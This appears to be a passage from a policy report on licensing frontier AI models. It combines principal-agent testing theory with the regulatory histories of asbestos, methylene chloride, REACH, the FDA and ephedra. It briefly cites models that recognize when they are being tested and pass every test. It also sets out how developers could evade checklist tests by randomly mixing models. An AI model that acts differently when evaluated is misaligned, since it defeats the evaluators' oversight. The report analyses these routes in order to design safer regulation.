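More testing helps less if developers apply with models they expect to fail. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) considers a drug company that can run a $10 million trial. An effective drug passes 80% of the time and a useless one 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. With twenty useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless, even though the trial has not changed.

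A company with a failing product applies whenever its chance of passing, multiplied by the revenue from approval, exceeds the cost of testing. To keep it away, the regulator needs

false-pass rate < cost of testing / revenue

If a model would earn $5 billion and a test costs $10 million, the false-pass rate must be below 0.2%. In the table, the test always costs $10 million and all revenue counts as profit.

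| Revenue if licensed | False-pass rate must be below | Average gain from bluffing if the rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 10% | −$5 million |
| $1 billion | 1% | $40 million |
| $5 billion | 0.2% | $240 million |
| $20 billion | 0.05% | $990 million |

Even a test that a dangerous model passes only one time in twenty gives the developer of a successful commercial model an incentive to bluff. Current AI tests may have a much higher false-pass rate. In the worked example in the section on evidence, one in five dangerous models could recognize when it was being tested and passed every test. The false-pass rate was therefore at least 20% however many tests the developer ran, and bluffing would be profitable for any model worth more than $50 million.

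Retries make the problem worse. After failing a $10 million evaluation, a developer might adjust the model slightly and repeat the evaluation for $100,000. The decision to retry would depend only on that smaller cost, so the false-pass rate would have to be below 0.002% to discourage it.

The authority could instead require a deposit that a developer would lose if its model failed. A deposit of about $253 million would deter bluffing on the $5 billion model even with a 5% false-pass rate. A developer with a safe model and an 80% chance of passing would lose about $51 million on average, which is little compared with $4 billion in expected revenue. A start-up hoping to earn $100 million could not put up $253 million, so the deposit would have to scale with expected revenue.

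Bates and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the FDA, assuming trials cost $50 million. If the FDA required two successful trials, a company that submitted a placebo for a $10 billion market would lose about $44 million on average. If one success in two trials were enough, it would gain $444 million on average. They acknowledge that the calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to the company's reputation and insurers' reluctance to pay for a doubtful drug, all of which discourage such submissions.

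The calculation also assumes that the company knows its product fails, which is seldom quite true. *Regulation with Experimentation*, by Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that regulators who require authorization should be lenient. Much of the difference comes from what each model assumes the company knows at the start. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the company has no private information when it begins, so a lenient standard mainly encourages research. In the model by Bates and colleagues, the company already knows whether its product works, so a lenient standard encourages companies to seek approval for products they know fail.

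AI developers are somewhere in between. The developer of the 10% model knows more about it than the authority does, but doesn't know which side of the line it is on. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, a 2024 follow-up to the work on bluffing, shows that the share of mistaken approvals depends on what applicants privately believe. A regulator that doesn't know those beliefs can estimate the share only if the decision to apply reveals them. Leniency is safer when a developer is honestly uncertain than when it is bluffing, but an authority can't easily tell which is the case.

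### Licences that grow with the evidence

A regulator can let a company's earnings depend on the strength of its evidence instead of setting a single pass mark. Bates and colleagues propose scoring the evidence with an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 for a failing product, and capping the company's earnings at the cost of the test times that score. A company that scored 50 on a $10 million test could earn up to $500 million. A company with a failing product could expect to earn no more than it had spent on the test, and the regulator would not need to know the size of the market.

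That leaves the risk that a company keeps testing until it has a lucky streak, then stops. A dangerous model with a 0.2% chance of passing each time has about an even chance of passing at least once in 350 attempts. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) shows that when the company collects its reward at the end, a scheme deters companies with failing products only if the average score for those products stays at or below 1 under every rule the company might use to decide when to stop. With a suitable running score, a failing product has at most a one in a hundred chance of ever reaching 100, however long the company keeps testing.

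The regulator can use this score to set milestones. Suppose a developer pays $10 million to enter, may earn $500 million when its score first reaches 100, and may earn another $5 billion when the score reaches 1,000. A failing model has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the first milestone and a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the second. Its developer therefore expects at most $5 million from each, which together would only repay the entry cost. The regulator could apply this scheme by limiting the number of customers at each stage, which would give a staged release like that of GPT-5.6 a rule for moving to the next stage.

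These schemes are weaker for AI because limiting a developer's earnings doesn't limit the harm its model can do. A useless drug sold to a tenth as many customers does about a tenth of the damage, but a single customer may cause a catastrophe with a dangerous model. The schemes also deter only developers that suspect their model would fail.

### Why checklists leave a gap

An AI licence would probably depend on several tests, and the way a law combines them can make perfect deterrence impossible. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study schemes that shift the burden of proof to AI providers, who each pay a fee to enter the market and receive a licence whose value depends on test evidence. Ideally, entry is worthwhile for every compliant provider and unprofitable for every non-compliant one. Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme can achieve this if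 and only if borderline cases and all random mixtures of non-compliant systems also count as non-compliant.

A checklist of separate tests usually violates this condition. Suppose a law requires a service to keep its rate of harmful answers below 6% for hacking requests and below 6% for biology requests.

| Service | Harmful hacking answers | Harmful biology answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 0% | Fails |
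| Model B | 0% | 10% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 5% | 5% | Passes |
| Model C, a single model | 5% | 5% | Passes |

The developer of A and B can toss a coin to choose which model answers each request, and the resulting service passes without any improvement to either model. This works because a system fails a checklist if it fails any item on it, and mixing systems that fail different items can dilute each failure until the mixture passes every item.

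Pricing the licence differently can't solve the problem. In the simplest version of the scheme, a provider's earnings depend on its answer to one randomly chosen request. If A and B each expect to earn no more than the entry fee, so does the mixture, because its expected earnings are the average of theirs. But C produces the same evidence as the mixture, so the scheme keeps out C too, even though C complies with the law. If the authority makes the licence generous enough for C to profit, A or B can profit too. A longer test would let the authority distinguish C from A and from B, but not from the mixture, so it couldn't license C without also licensing a service made of two forbidden models.

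Singh and colleagues simulated this kind of evasion with a provider that mixed three prohibited patterns of results equally. A regulator granted the licence if it compared the mixture with each pattern separately, but not if it tested against every possible mixture.

Testing against every mixture is the conservative solution, but it penalizes honest providers like C. A law could instead limit the total, for example by requiring the two rates to add up to less than 8%. A, B, C and the mixture would all fail, and a model with 3% on each test would pass. But a model with 7% on hacking and none on biology would also pass, so the law would no longer limit hacking separately.

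The theorem assumes that the authority sees only a system's outputs. An inspector with access to the developer's servers would find two models and a program that chooses between them, and could test each model alone. A statute could then treat a service as over the danger line if any of its models is. This is another reason to give evaluators deep access, but the approach depends on the developer showing them everything it runs.

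### How developers might respond to licensing

Random mixing is one way to split a model. A developer could also get separate licenses for a model that plans research and one that writes code, then let customers connect them. Or it could describe a new model as an update to a licensed one. Both tactics are conjecture for now, although EU developers already have a similar reason to stay just under a computing threshold.

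Prolonged internal use already has a precedent in Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's staff worked with daily while it was not on general release, for reasons unrelated to licensing law. If the law required a licence only for release, a developer that expected a refusal could keep its most dangerous models for internal research, where outsiders see the least, and apply later with a less dangerous one.

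Developers might also move to another country. Carpenter suggests that countries with cheaper requirements might attract more laboratory activity, though he gives no data on AI companies. He thinks harmonized rules would matter much more for AI than for medicines because the risks could spread across borders. Developers' incentive to move would depend on what the licence covers. A company can avoid a licence for training by training elsewhere, but if the law covers sales, it would have to give up its customers in that country.

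Critics of licensing often predict it will protect established companies. A $10 million evaluation costs 0.2% of revenue for a model that earns $5 billion and 10% for one that earns $100 million, so the fixed cost burdens small developers more. Sam Altman asked for licensing in 2023, which fits the suspicion that large companies welcome this advantage, but his stated reasons may have been sincere.

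The effect on mistakes is less obvious. In the model by Carpenter and Ting, larger firms can test more cheaply. False clearances are more common for large firms and false stops for small ones after a short period of testing, but the pattern reverses after a long period. Their analysis of FDA drug approvals supported the surprising half of this prediction, that false clearances become rarer as firms get larger under particular conditions. Nobody knows whether AI licensing would follow the same pattern, but an authority should not assume that a short set of tests from a famous company is more reliable than one from a newcomer.

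### How developers might respond to designation

When the authority has to act first, a developer gains by releasing quickly, because every new customer raises the cost of a halt. In the earlier example, a false clearance would cost $99 billion and a false stop $1 billion, so the break-even probability is 1%. If a year of sales raises the cost of a false stop to $20 billion because hospitals and software companies now depend on the model, the break-even probability rises to about 17%. By this reasoning, the 10% model, which should not have gone on sale, should stay on sale once people rely on it. Anthropic's October draft would strengthen the incentive by requiring the court to consider the harm a halt would do to users. No study shows that AI companies hurry for this reason, and competition gives them many other reasons to hurry.

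Silence about bad results has been documented for longer. *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (Wagner, 2024) describes how corporations, particularly in the biomedical field, have put off legal responsibility by controlling the research on their own products. Wagner (2004) reported that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public research that suggests they cause harm. The evidence of such behavior among AI developers is weaker. Anthropic's public report in August sounded more certain about the pace of its research than the private version did, but the company let METR read both versions and report the difference.

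Suing is attractive when a developer can keep selling during the case. For a model that earns $5 billion a year, or about $14 million a day, a $20 million lawsuit pays for itself if it delays a halt by two days. MetLife and ByteDance both challenged their designations in court, although their cases concerned stricter supervision and each company had a serious legal argument. The incentive depends more on whether sales can continue until the court rules than on who bears the burden of persuasion. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order would normally remain in force during the lawsuit, so a developer would gain nothing from delay, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could keep selling until the judge decided.

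### Which regime needs the remedies more

The usual ways to keep developers from withholding evidence are duties to disclose test results, penalties for failing to disclose them, and protection for employees who report problems. Designation needs all three more than licensing does, because the authority can't make its case without evidence and the developer has most of it.

However, a duty to disclose test results can discourage developers from testing. In the earlier example, the developer avoided the test because the authority could demand the result. If it could have kept the result secret, testing would have cost only $10 million and might have persuaded it to fix the model. A duty to disclose therefore has to come with a duty to test. *Deciphering the Chemical Soup* proposes a similar duty for chemicals, under which failing to test would itself be a public nuisance, even without proof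 of injury. An AI statute could fine a developer for each missing evaluation, or let the authority presume that the model would have failed it. Licensing already requires testing, since the developer can't get permission without the evaluation.

Penalties for withholding results have to be very large to deter developers, unless the authority is likely to find out. Suppose a developer has a bad result that would end sales of a model and lose it $5 billion in revenue. If it hides the result and is caught, it loses the revenue and pays a penalty. With a 20% chance of discovery, the penalty would have to exceed $20 billion to make disclosure the better choice. With a 60% chance, about $3.3 billion would be enough. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in sales, which would deter concealment only if the chance of discovery were above about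 77%.

Whistleblower protection raises that chance and imposes little burden. It also discourages deliberate ignorance to some extent, because an employee cannot reveal the result of a test that nobody ran but can report that managers cancelled it. Protection should therefore cover reports about missing tests as well as hidden results, and should not require the employee to show that the model is dangerous. A statute could also protect a developer that tests thoroughly, reports a danger promptly and withdraws the model, by barring the use of the test result to fine it for the period before the discovery. This would give the developer some of the immunity that Wagner found missing for chemical makers, without protecting a company that knew of the danger and continued.

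Licensing still needs penalties for selective reporting, because a developer that needs good results to get a license has a reason to leave out bad ones. Registering tests in advance makes omissions visible. Employees are the most likely source of information about unlicensed internal use.

Licensing removes a developer's incentive to avoid testing, but only until the authority grants the licence. After that, a new test can only put the licence at risk. Some evidence also appears only once people use a product. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, study when a regulator in that situation should promise not to reopen its decision, given that undoing an activity is costly. Such a promise would be reckless for a dangerous model. But if the authority can revoke a licence only by proving danger, the developer again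 has a reason to avoid testing. A licence that expired unless the developer supplied fresh test results would give it a reason to keep testing.

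## What chemicals, medicines and dietary supplements show

For decades, regulators have applied opposite burdens of proof to similar products. If a chemical was on the American market in 1979, companies could keep selling it until the government proved it too risky, but a company that invented a similar chemical a year later had to notify the government before making it. A company can sell ephedrine as a drug only for uses the FDA has accepted. Until 2004, however, it could sell ephedrine extracted from a plant as a dietary supplement unless the FDA proved it unsafe.

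Such comparisons can't prove that the burden of proof caused the different results. Legislators tend to demand advance proof for products they already consider dangerous. A mistaken ban does more harm when a product is already on sale, because its customers and workers lose from it. Agencies also have different budgets, and some courts review their decisions more closely than others. The number of bans doesn't measure success, because an agency that restricted five chemicals might have overlooked hundreds of dangerous ones or might have been right to leave nearly all the rest alone. The histories are better evidence of how each procedure works in practice.

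### Existing and new chemicals in the United States

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict any chemical that presented an "unreasonable risk" to health or the environment. About 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce when the agency began its reviews in 1979, and companies did not have to show anything to keep selling them. A company with a new chemical had to notify the EPA at least 90 days before manufacturing it, which gave the agency time to object.

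The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two groups. The table uses figures from GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005).

| | Chemicals on the market by 1979 | New chemicals, 1979 to 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Number | About 62,000 | About 32,000 submitted |
| Default outcome | Companies keep selling | Companies may start after 90 days unless the EPA acts |
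| Testing | The EPA required it for fewer than 200 | Companies did not have to test before applying |
| EPA review | About 2% | Every submission |
| Result | Restrictions on five chemicals or groups of chemicals | Some action to reduce risk for more than 3,500 |

The EPA acted on about 11% of new chemicals and restricted roughly one in 12,000 existing ones. GAO's *Toxic Substances Control Act* (1994) counted nine controlled chemicals, apparently by including four new ones that the EPA restricted in 1984.

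These figures exaggerate the contrast. Companies withdrew more than 1,600 of the new chemicals themselves, sometimes for commercial reasons, and for about 570 others the EPA only required another notice before any significant new use. But the agency clearly had more leverage before sales began. When it asked for test data, companies often dropped a new chemical because they doubted that sales would cover the cost of the tests, while a company already earning money from an old chemical had no reason to drop it so easily. These withdrawals must have removed some harmless chemicals along with dangerous ones.

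To order tests on an existing chemical, the EPA had to find that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed. It also had to find that existing data were inadequate and that testing was necessary. According to GAO's *Chemical Regulation*, the agency therefore had to demonstrate risk before it could ask for the information needed to demonstrate it. By 1990, according to GAO's *Toxic Substances* (1990), the EPA had completed test data for only six chemicals. In 1998, the agency looked for public data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a full set of six basic measurements for about 7% of them, and none of the six for 43%.

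Voluntary agreements filled some of the gap. The EPA began negotiating testing agreements with companies in 1979, but in 1984 a federal court held that it could not use them to avoid the statute's formal process. The agency then wrote rules for enforceable agreements, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. Testing under these agreements usually began within a year, faster than the EPA could issue a rule. But they worked only for companies willing to sign. In a later voluntary program, companies declined to supply data on about 300 high-volume chemicals.

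The process for new chemicals was also far weaker than drug approval. Companies rarely tested a chemical before submitting it, so EPA scientists predicted its toxicity from chemicals with similar molecular structures. The agency believed its models produced more false alarms than missed dangers, but that belief rested on limited validation. Companies also estimated how much of a chemical they would make and how people would use it, and in most cases they did not have to tell the EPA if production later grew.

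### How the EPA lost its ban on asbestos

Asbestos was one of the strongest cases the EPA could have brought. Workers who breathe its fibers can develop lung cancer, mesothelioma (a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen) or asbestosis (scarring of the lungs). The agency announced in 1979 that it might regulate asbestos. A panel reviewed more than one hundred studies, and in 1986 the EPA concluded that asbestos posed an unreasonable risk. The options it proposed that year included banning some products at once and phasing out the rest through permits. After two more years of comments and hearings, the agency issued a final rule in 1989 that would ban most asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996.

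The EPA estimated that the ban would save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if it discounted future lives as economists discount future money. The ban would cost $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down most of the rule in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991).

The EPA had to meet a fairly low standard of proof, "substantial evidence", which the court described as less than the weight of the evidence and consistent with two opposite conclusions. The agency lost because it had to meet that standard on so many points.

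Under the statute, the EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately, from a list ranging from a total ban to warning labels and notices. The court read this to mean that an agency that wanted a ban had to start with the mildest measure and show why each in turn was inadequate. The EPA had considered five versions of a ban that differed only in their dates, and had compared a total ban only with no further action under the act. It had also rejected labels and workplace controls without calculating how many lives they would save or what they would cost. The EPA believed that no exposure was completely safe, but the court said that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

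The way the EPA counted benefits also hurt its case. It counted only lives saved up to 2000, although asbestos diseases can take decades to appear, and treated lives saved after that as an unquantified extra benefit. On its figures, some parts of the ban looked too expensive for the benefits they would bring.

| Product | Lives saved over thirteen years | Cost | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipe | About 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
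| Roof shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |

The court accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case, but not that they could justify any cost, however high. It also refused to let the EPA rely on some exposure estimates it had adopted after the hearings, when the manufacturers could no longer cross-examine anyone about them. These estimates raised the predicted number of deaths avoided from 120 to 168.

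Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths the EPA expected to prevent. The court called this the agency's most impressive work and suggested it might have upheld this part of the ban if the manufacturers had disputed only the figures. But a study the EPA had commissioned raised doubts about whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would work safely in cars designed for asbestos ones. If they did not, the ban might cause more deaths on the roads than it prevented from disease, and the EPA had not investigated this. It also had not properly compared the cancer risk from asbestos pipe with the risk from making plastic or iron pipe.

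The EPA had to answer credible evidence from manufacturers that a substitute was dangerous, but the court did not expect the agency to test every substitute. The manufacturers thus had a burden of production on substitutes, and once they met it, the agency had the burden of persuasion.

An AI authority under a similar statute would face the same number of arguments. To stop the 10% model, it might have to show that vetting customers, filtering answers, monitoring use and delaying the release would each be inadequate. If it had an independent 80% chance of winning each argument, it would have only a 41% chance of winning all four. The court was right that an agency should compare milder measures, but a statute need not make the authority rule out every alternative before acting. It could require the authority to consider a few reasonable ones and the developer to propose any others.

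The court had sent the rule back without forbidding a ban, so the EPA could have repaired its analysis and tried again, but it did not. According to Rothschild (2024), the act was "long considered a dead letter" after the ruling. EPA officials told GAO in 2006 that the legal standards had generally discouraged them from restricting existing chemicals. The agency also held back because it preferred to use other environmental laws.

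The ruling left part of the rule in place. The EPA could still ban new uses of asbestos and products that companies had stopped making by July 1989, and the court upheld its decision to treat all types of asbestos fiber alike. Asbestos use in the United States had already been falling since 1973, when it peaked at about 800,000 tons. Lawsuits by sick workers were a major reason companies moved away from it. Use therefore kept falling after the ban failed, though probably more slowly than it would have under the ban.

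### The 2016 reform and two rulings in 2026

In 2016 Congress amended the chemicals act, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and letting the EPA order tests without first finding a risk. The agency had to ignore costs when deciding whether a risk was unreasonable, but still had to consider them when choosing a restriction. It also had to make a finding about each new chemical before manufacture could begin, whereas previously a company could proceed if the agency took no action. For existing chemicals, Congress set the agency a schedule for reviews, which it has mostly missed, and left it the burden of showing an unreasonable risk.

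Bloomberg Law's *Judges Mull Impact of EPA’s Worker Safety Issue in Solvent Rule* (2025) describes the first court case about a restriction under the new mandate. The case concerned methylene chloride, a solvent used in paint strippers and industry. A 2024 rule would have banned 40 of its 53 uses and strictly controlled the rest. For example, it would have limited the average concentration in the air over an eight-hour shift to 2 parts per million, compared with 25 under existing workplace rules. The Fifth Circuit vacated the whole rule on September 15, 2026, in *East Fork Enterprises v. EPA*.

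Jones (2026), in *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*, explains two of the court's main objections. The EPA had made a single finding of risk for the chemical as a whole, but the court held that it needed one for each use. The agency had also assumed that workers wore no protective equipment, and the court found no substantial evidence for that assumption. Bergeson, Engler and Schmit (2026), in *The East Fork Decision*, stress that the agency may not dismiss information in its records without a robust justification.

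The EPA had earlier assessed the uses one by one. *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners' Petition for Review* (Bergeson, 2026) recounts that the agency's 2020 evaluation, from President Trump's first term, found an unreasonable health risk in 47 of the 53. The agency later replaced those findings with the broader one. When the case reached oral argument in 2025, under another new administration, the agency chose not to defend some of its own policies. Designation depends on officials who want to defend it in court, as the government's decision to drop its appeal against MetLife also shows.

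The asbestos rule fared better. In March 2024, the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that companies still imported. These included some brakes and gaskets and the equipment that makes chlorine. The agency began to reconsider the ban in 2025 but stopped that July. Chemical industry associations argued in court that the ban went too far, while a union and several health groups argued that it did not go far enough.

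On November 19, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all these challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026) because no challenger had proved standing, meaning a concrete injury that entitled it to sue. The burden of proof again decided the outcome, but this time the challengers bore it. The industry associations had not shown which affected companies were members. The union described thousands of exposed workers but did not name one, as Gelman (2026) points out in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*.

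The ban therefore stands, 47 years after the EPA first said it might act. Gelman calls it the first asbestos ban under the act to outlast an appeal. But no court has decided whether the evidence for it was good enough, and the judges declined to discuss what the methylene chloride decision would mean for similar rules. The EPA has meanwhile proposed to narrow its future evaluations, which could leave out particular uses, and exposures the agency thinks unlikely to create an unreasonable risk (Latham & Watkins, *Toxic Substances Control Act in Transition*, 2026).

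### How the EU divides the burden

The European Union had a similar gap between old and new chemicals. About 100,000 substances that were on the market by 1981 were exempt from the tests required for new ones. In 2007 the EU closed the gap with REACH, a regulation on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals. REACH assigns the burden of proof differently at each of these stages.

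| Stage | Who has to show what | What companies may do in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A company that makes or imports at least one tonne a year supplies safety data | Start selling three weeks after submitting the file, unless the agency objects |
| Restriction | Authorities show an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU | Keep selling |
| Authorisation of listed substances | Users show that they control the risk, or that the benefits outweigh it and no suitable alternative exists | Continue after the cut-off date if they applied in time |

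The slogan for registration is "no data, no market". Companies had until 2018 to register the substances they already sold, starting with those they made in the largest quantities. By the final deadline, more than 13,000 companies had submitted about 88,000 registrations covering 21,551 substances, according to the European Chemicals Agency. The EPA had to make a separate legal finding each time it ordered tests, and in its first quarter-century it ordered them for fewer than 200 chemicals.

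Many of the files were poor, however. In 2018 the European agency checked 286 registrations in detail and found important information missing in 211 of them. It picked substances that might be of concern, so the share for all registrations may be lower. The companies could generally keep selling while they filled the gaps. The EU originally required the agency to check only 5% of registrations, which gave companies little reason to worry about a weak file. It raised the minimum to 20% in 2020. A rule that requires AI developers to submit safety cases could fail in the same way unless somebody reads them and bad ones have consequences.

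Restrictions are slow in Europe as well. In November 2017, the European Commission asked for a proposal to restrict microplastics, tiny plastic particles added to products such as cosmetics. The chemicals agency proposed a restriction in January 2019, its scientific committees finished their opinions about two years later, and the Commission adopted the restriction in September 2023. Between 2009 and September 2023, the EU added about twenty entries to its list of restrictions. The EPA has been slower, but twenty is still few compared with more than 21,000 registered substances.

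Europe banned asbestos through a 1999 directive rather than through REACH. The directive required member states to ban nearly all remaining uses by 2005, and the authorities had to justify it. European authorities also restricted methylene chloride in paint strippers more than a decade before the EPA's broader rule. So regulators can restrict dangerous products even when they bear the burden of proof. Europe's regulators probably succeeded partly because EU courts overturn complex technical judgments mainly for manifest errors, whereas the American judges examined the EPA's calculations product by product. How closely courts review the evidence may matter more than which side has to produce it.

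The strictest part of REACH is the authorisation stage. In 2016 the Commission authorised a company to sell two lead-based pigments for uses such as road markings, although it was still unsure whether safer alternatives existed. Sweden sued, and in 2019 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation. The company had to prove that no suitable alternative was available, so the Commission could not approve the application while that remained uncertain. The rule was nearly the opposite in *Corrosion Proof Fittings*, where incomplete evidence about substitutes counted against the government, which lost.

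### Drug approval and its delays

Richardson-Merrell applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in September 1960, when the 1938 law still gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a new drug. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the safety data inadequate and repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. Thalidomide was still not on sale in the United States in November 1961, when doctors in Germany linked it to severe birth defects. It harmed about 10,000 children worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, because the company had given doctors more than two million tablets, supposedly for research, while its application was pending.

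In 1962, Congress began requiring companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and to obtain the FDA's explicit approval. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, argued that the change did more harm than good. The number of new drugs fell from an average of about 40 a year in the decade before the amendments to about 16 a year afterward. Peltzman estimated from earlier trends that it would have stayed near its old level without the law. He concluded that the amendments' cost to patients was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all their prescriptions, even after accounting for the money they no longer wasted on ineffective drugs.

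Critics object that other things changed too. The number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962, and thalidomide made companies and doctors more cautious everywhere. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) tried to separate the causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness in the 1960s. Over that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline reflects every cause except the American law, the law halved research productivity, a large effect but much smaller than the whole decline.

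Counting new drugs also gives a breakthrough the same weight as a useless pill. After 1962 the FDA reviewed the effectiveness of medicines it had approved on safety grounds alone. By 1984 it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products (about 31%) ineffective for their claimed uses. Some of the drugs missing after 1962 would presumably have been ineffective too. Still, Peltzman was right that the people a regulator harms by refusing a good drug are hard to see. Victims of a bad drug can testify before Congress, but people who die because a treatment was withheld usually never learn that it existed.

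Later experience suggests that slow review caused much of the harm. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and in return the agency promised to meet deadlines. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They estimated the loss at no more than about 56,000 years of life, even if faster review caused all the harm from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. Congress had reduced the delay while still requiring companies to prove that their drugs worked.

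The standard of proof may matter more. The FDA conventionally accepts a trial result only if a useless drug would do that well at most 2.5% of the time. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best threshold for each of 25 deadly diseases by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. For pancreatic cancer, which usually kills quickly and had no good treatment, the best threshold was at least 23.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was as low as 1.2%.

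The table shows what those thresholds would mean for 100 useless drugs and 100 effective ones. It assumes a trial large enough to detect an effective drug 80% of the time at the usual threshold.

| Threshold | Useless drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2% | 1 | 29 |
| 2.5% | 2 or 3 | 20 |
| 23.9% | 24 | 2 |

The FDA can be too strict for one disease and too lenient for another under the same rule. A single standard for every AI model would likewise be too strict for some models and too lenient for others. Isakov and colleagues could use national data on how many people each disease kills or disables, but no such data exist for most of the harms a frontier model might cause.

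### Why ephedra stayed on sale for a decade

Ephedra is a shrub that contains ephedrine and related stimulants. Companies sold it in pills for weight loss and athletic performance. The FDA began receiving reports of injuries in the early 1990s. In 1994 Congress passed a law that let companies sell most dietary supplements without approval. To remove one from the market, the FDA had to show that it presented a "significant or unreasonable risk" of illness or injury, and the government bore the burden of proof on every element of the case.

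In 1997 the FDA proposed limiting ephedrine-type stimulants in dietary supplements to 8 milligrams per serving and 24 milligrams per day. The GAO found in 1999 that the FDA had too little evidence for those particular limits, and the FDA withdrew them the next year. The FDA had relied largely on voluntary and often incomplete injury reports from consumers and doctors.

Companies had better information than the FDA. Metabolife, the largest seller, had logged more than 14,000 complaints about its ephedra product, but the FDA did not get them until 2002. GAO found that they included reports of 18 heart attacks, 26 strokes, 43 seizures and five deaths. The complaints would have helped the agency decide what to investigate, though they did not prove that ephedra was the cause, since some people who take any popular product will have a stroke. The law did not require companies to hand them over.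 Congress first required supplement sellers to report serious injuries in 2006.

A better-known death came in February 2003, when Steve Bechler, a 23-year-old baseball pitcher who had taken ephedra, died of heatstroke. A government-funded review that year found that ephedra helped people lose about a kilogram a month more than a placebo in the short term, and at least doubled the odds of side effects such as palpitations. The FDA's final rule, issued in February 2004, banned the supplements at any dose from April. By then the agency had compiled more than 133,000 pages of evidence and, according to The Legal Examiner's *10th Circuit Court of Appeals in Denver Rules on Ephedra*, had found more than 150 deaths that might have been linked to the herb.

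The seller Nutraceutical sued. It recommended 10 milligrams a day or less, and its lawyers argued that the evidence of harm came from higher doses. In April 2005 a federal judge in Utah, Tena Campbell, agreed. She also held that the FDA should not have weighed ephedra's risks against its benefits, because that would in effect make companies prove a supplement was useful before selling it.

An appeals court reversed her decision in August 2006. It held that officials can judge whether a risk is unreasonable only by considering the supplement's benefits. According to New Hope Network (2006), the court found that the FDA had met its burden by a preponderance of the evidence, even for low doses. The U.S. District Court for the District of Utah then ruled for the agency in March (*Nutraceutical Corp. v. Von Eschenbach*, 2007), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May.

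The FDA had little direct evidence about the lowest doses and inferred the danger partly from how ephedrine affects the heart and blood pressure. It could win on that evidence because the benefit was so small. In the break-even formula, a *B* close to zero means that even a low probability of serious harm justifies a ban. The EPA had much more research on asbestos but lost, partly because asbestos brakes and pipes were useful and the agency had not shown that substitutes were safer. An authority trying to stop a valuable AI model would be in a position more like the EPA's.

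Phenylpropanolamine, a chemical relative of ephedrine, left the market faster. It was a common ingredient in nonprescription diet pills and cold medicines, and as a drug it needed the FDA's acceptance. The agency still had doubts about its safety, so manufacturers paid for a large study at Yale University. The study found in 2000 that women who took it to lose weight were about 16 times as likely to have a bleeding stroke as women who did not. This estimate rested on only seven users, six of whom had had strokes, and the true ratio could have been anywhere from 1.5 to more than 180. The FDA nevertheless asked companies that November to stop selling the drug, and most quickly did.

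The comparison between the two substances is imperfect, because manufacturers of phenylpropanolamine also feared lawsuits and could easily switch to other ingredients. But the FDA's doubts about the drug led the industry to pay for research, while sellers of ephedra could wait for the agency to find the evidence.

### What carries over to AI

Drug regulators can learn from thousands of similar applications, and after twenty years they can check how many approved drugs were useless. An AI authority might review a few dozen frontier models a year, each more capable than the last. It could not choose a threshold as Isakov and colleagues did, because it would not know how often dangerous models pass its tests. The EPA's method of judging a new chemical from similar ones would help with less capable models, which resemble others already in use, but the most capable model yet built could not be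 compared with a tested model of equal capability.

Officials in these cases could also count the harms, at least eventually, by estimating deaths from asbestos or collecting reports of strokes. Some damage from AI, such as losses from fraud or cyberattacks, can also be counted, and an authority could build a case about it much as the FDA did. Reducing the chance that a model escapes human control would be closer to what the asbestos court called an unquantified benefit, which could tip a close case but not justify a very costly ban. A legislature that wants an AI authority to act on such dangers should say in the statute that the authority need not quantify them.

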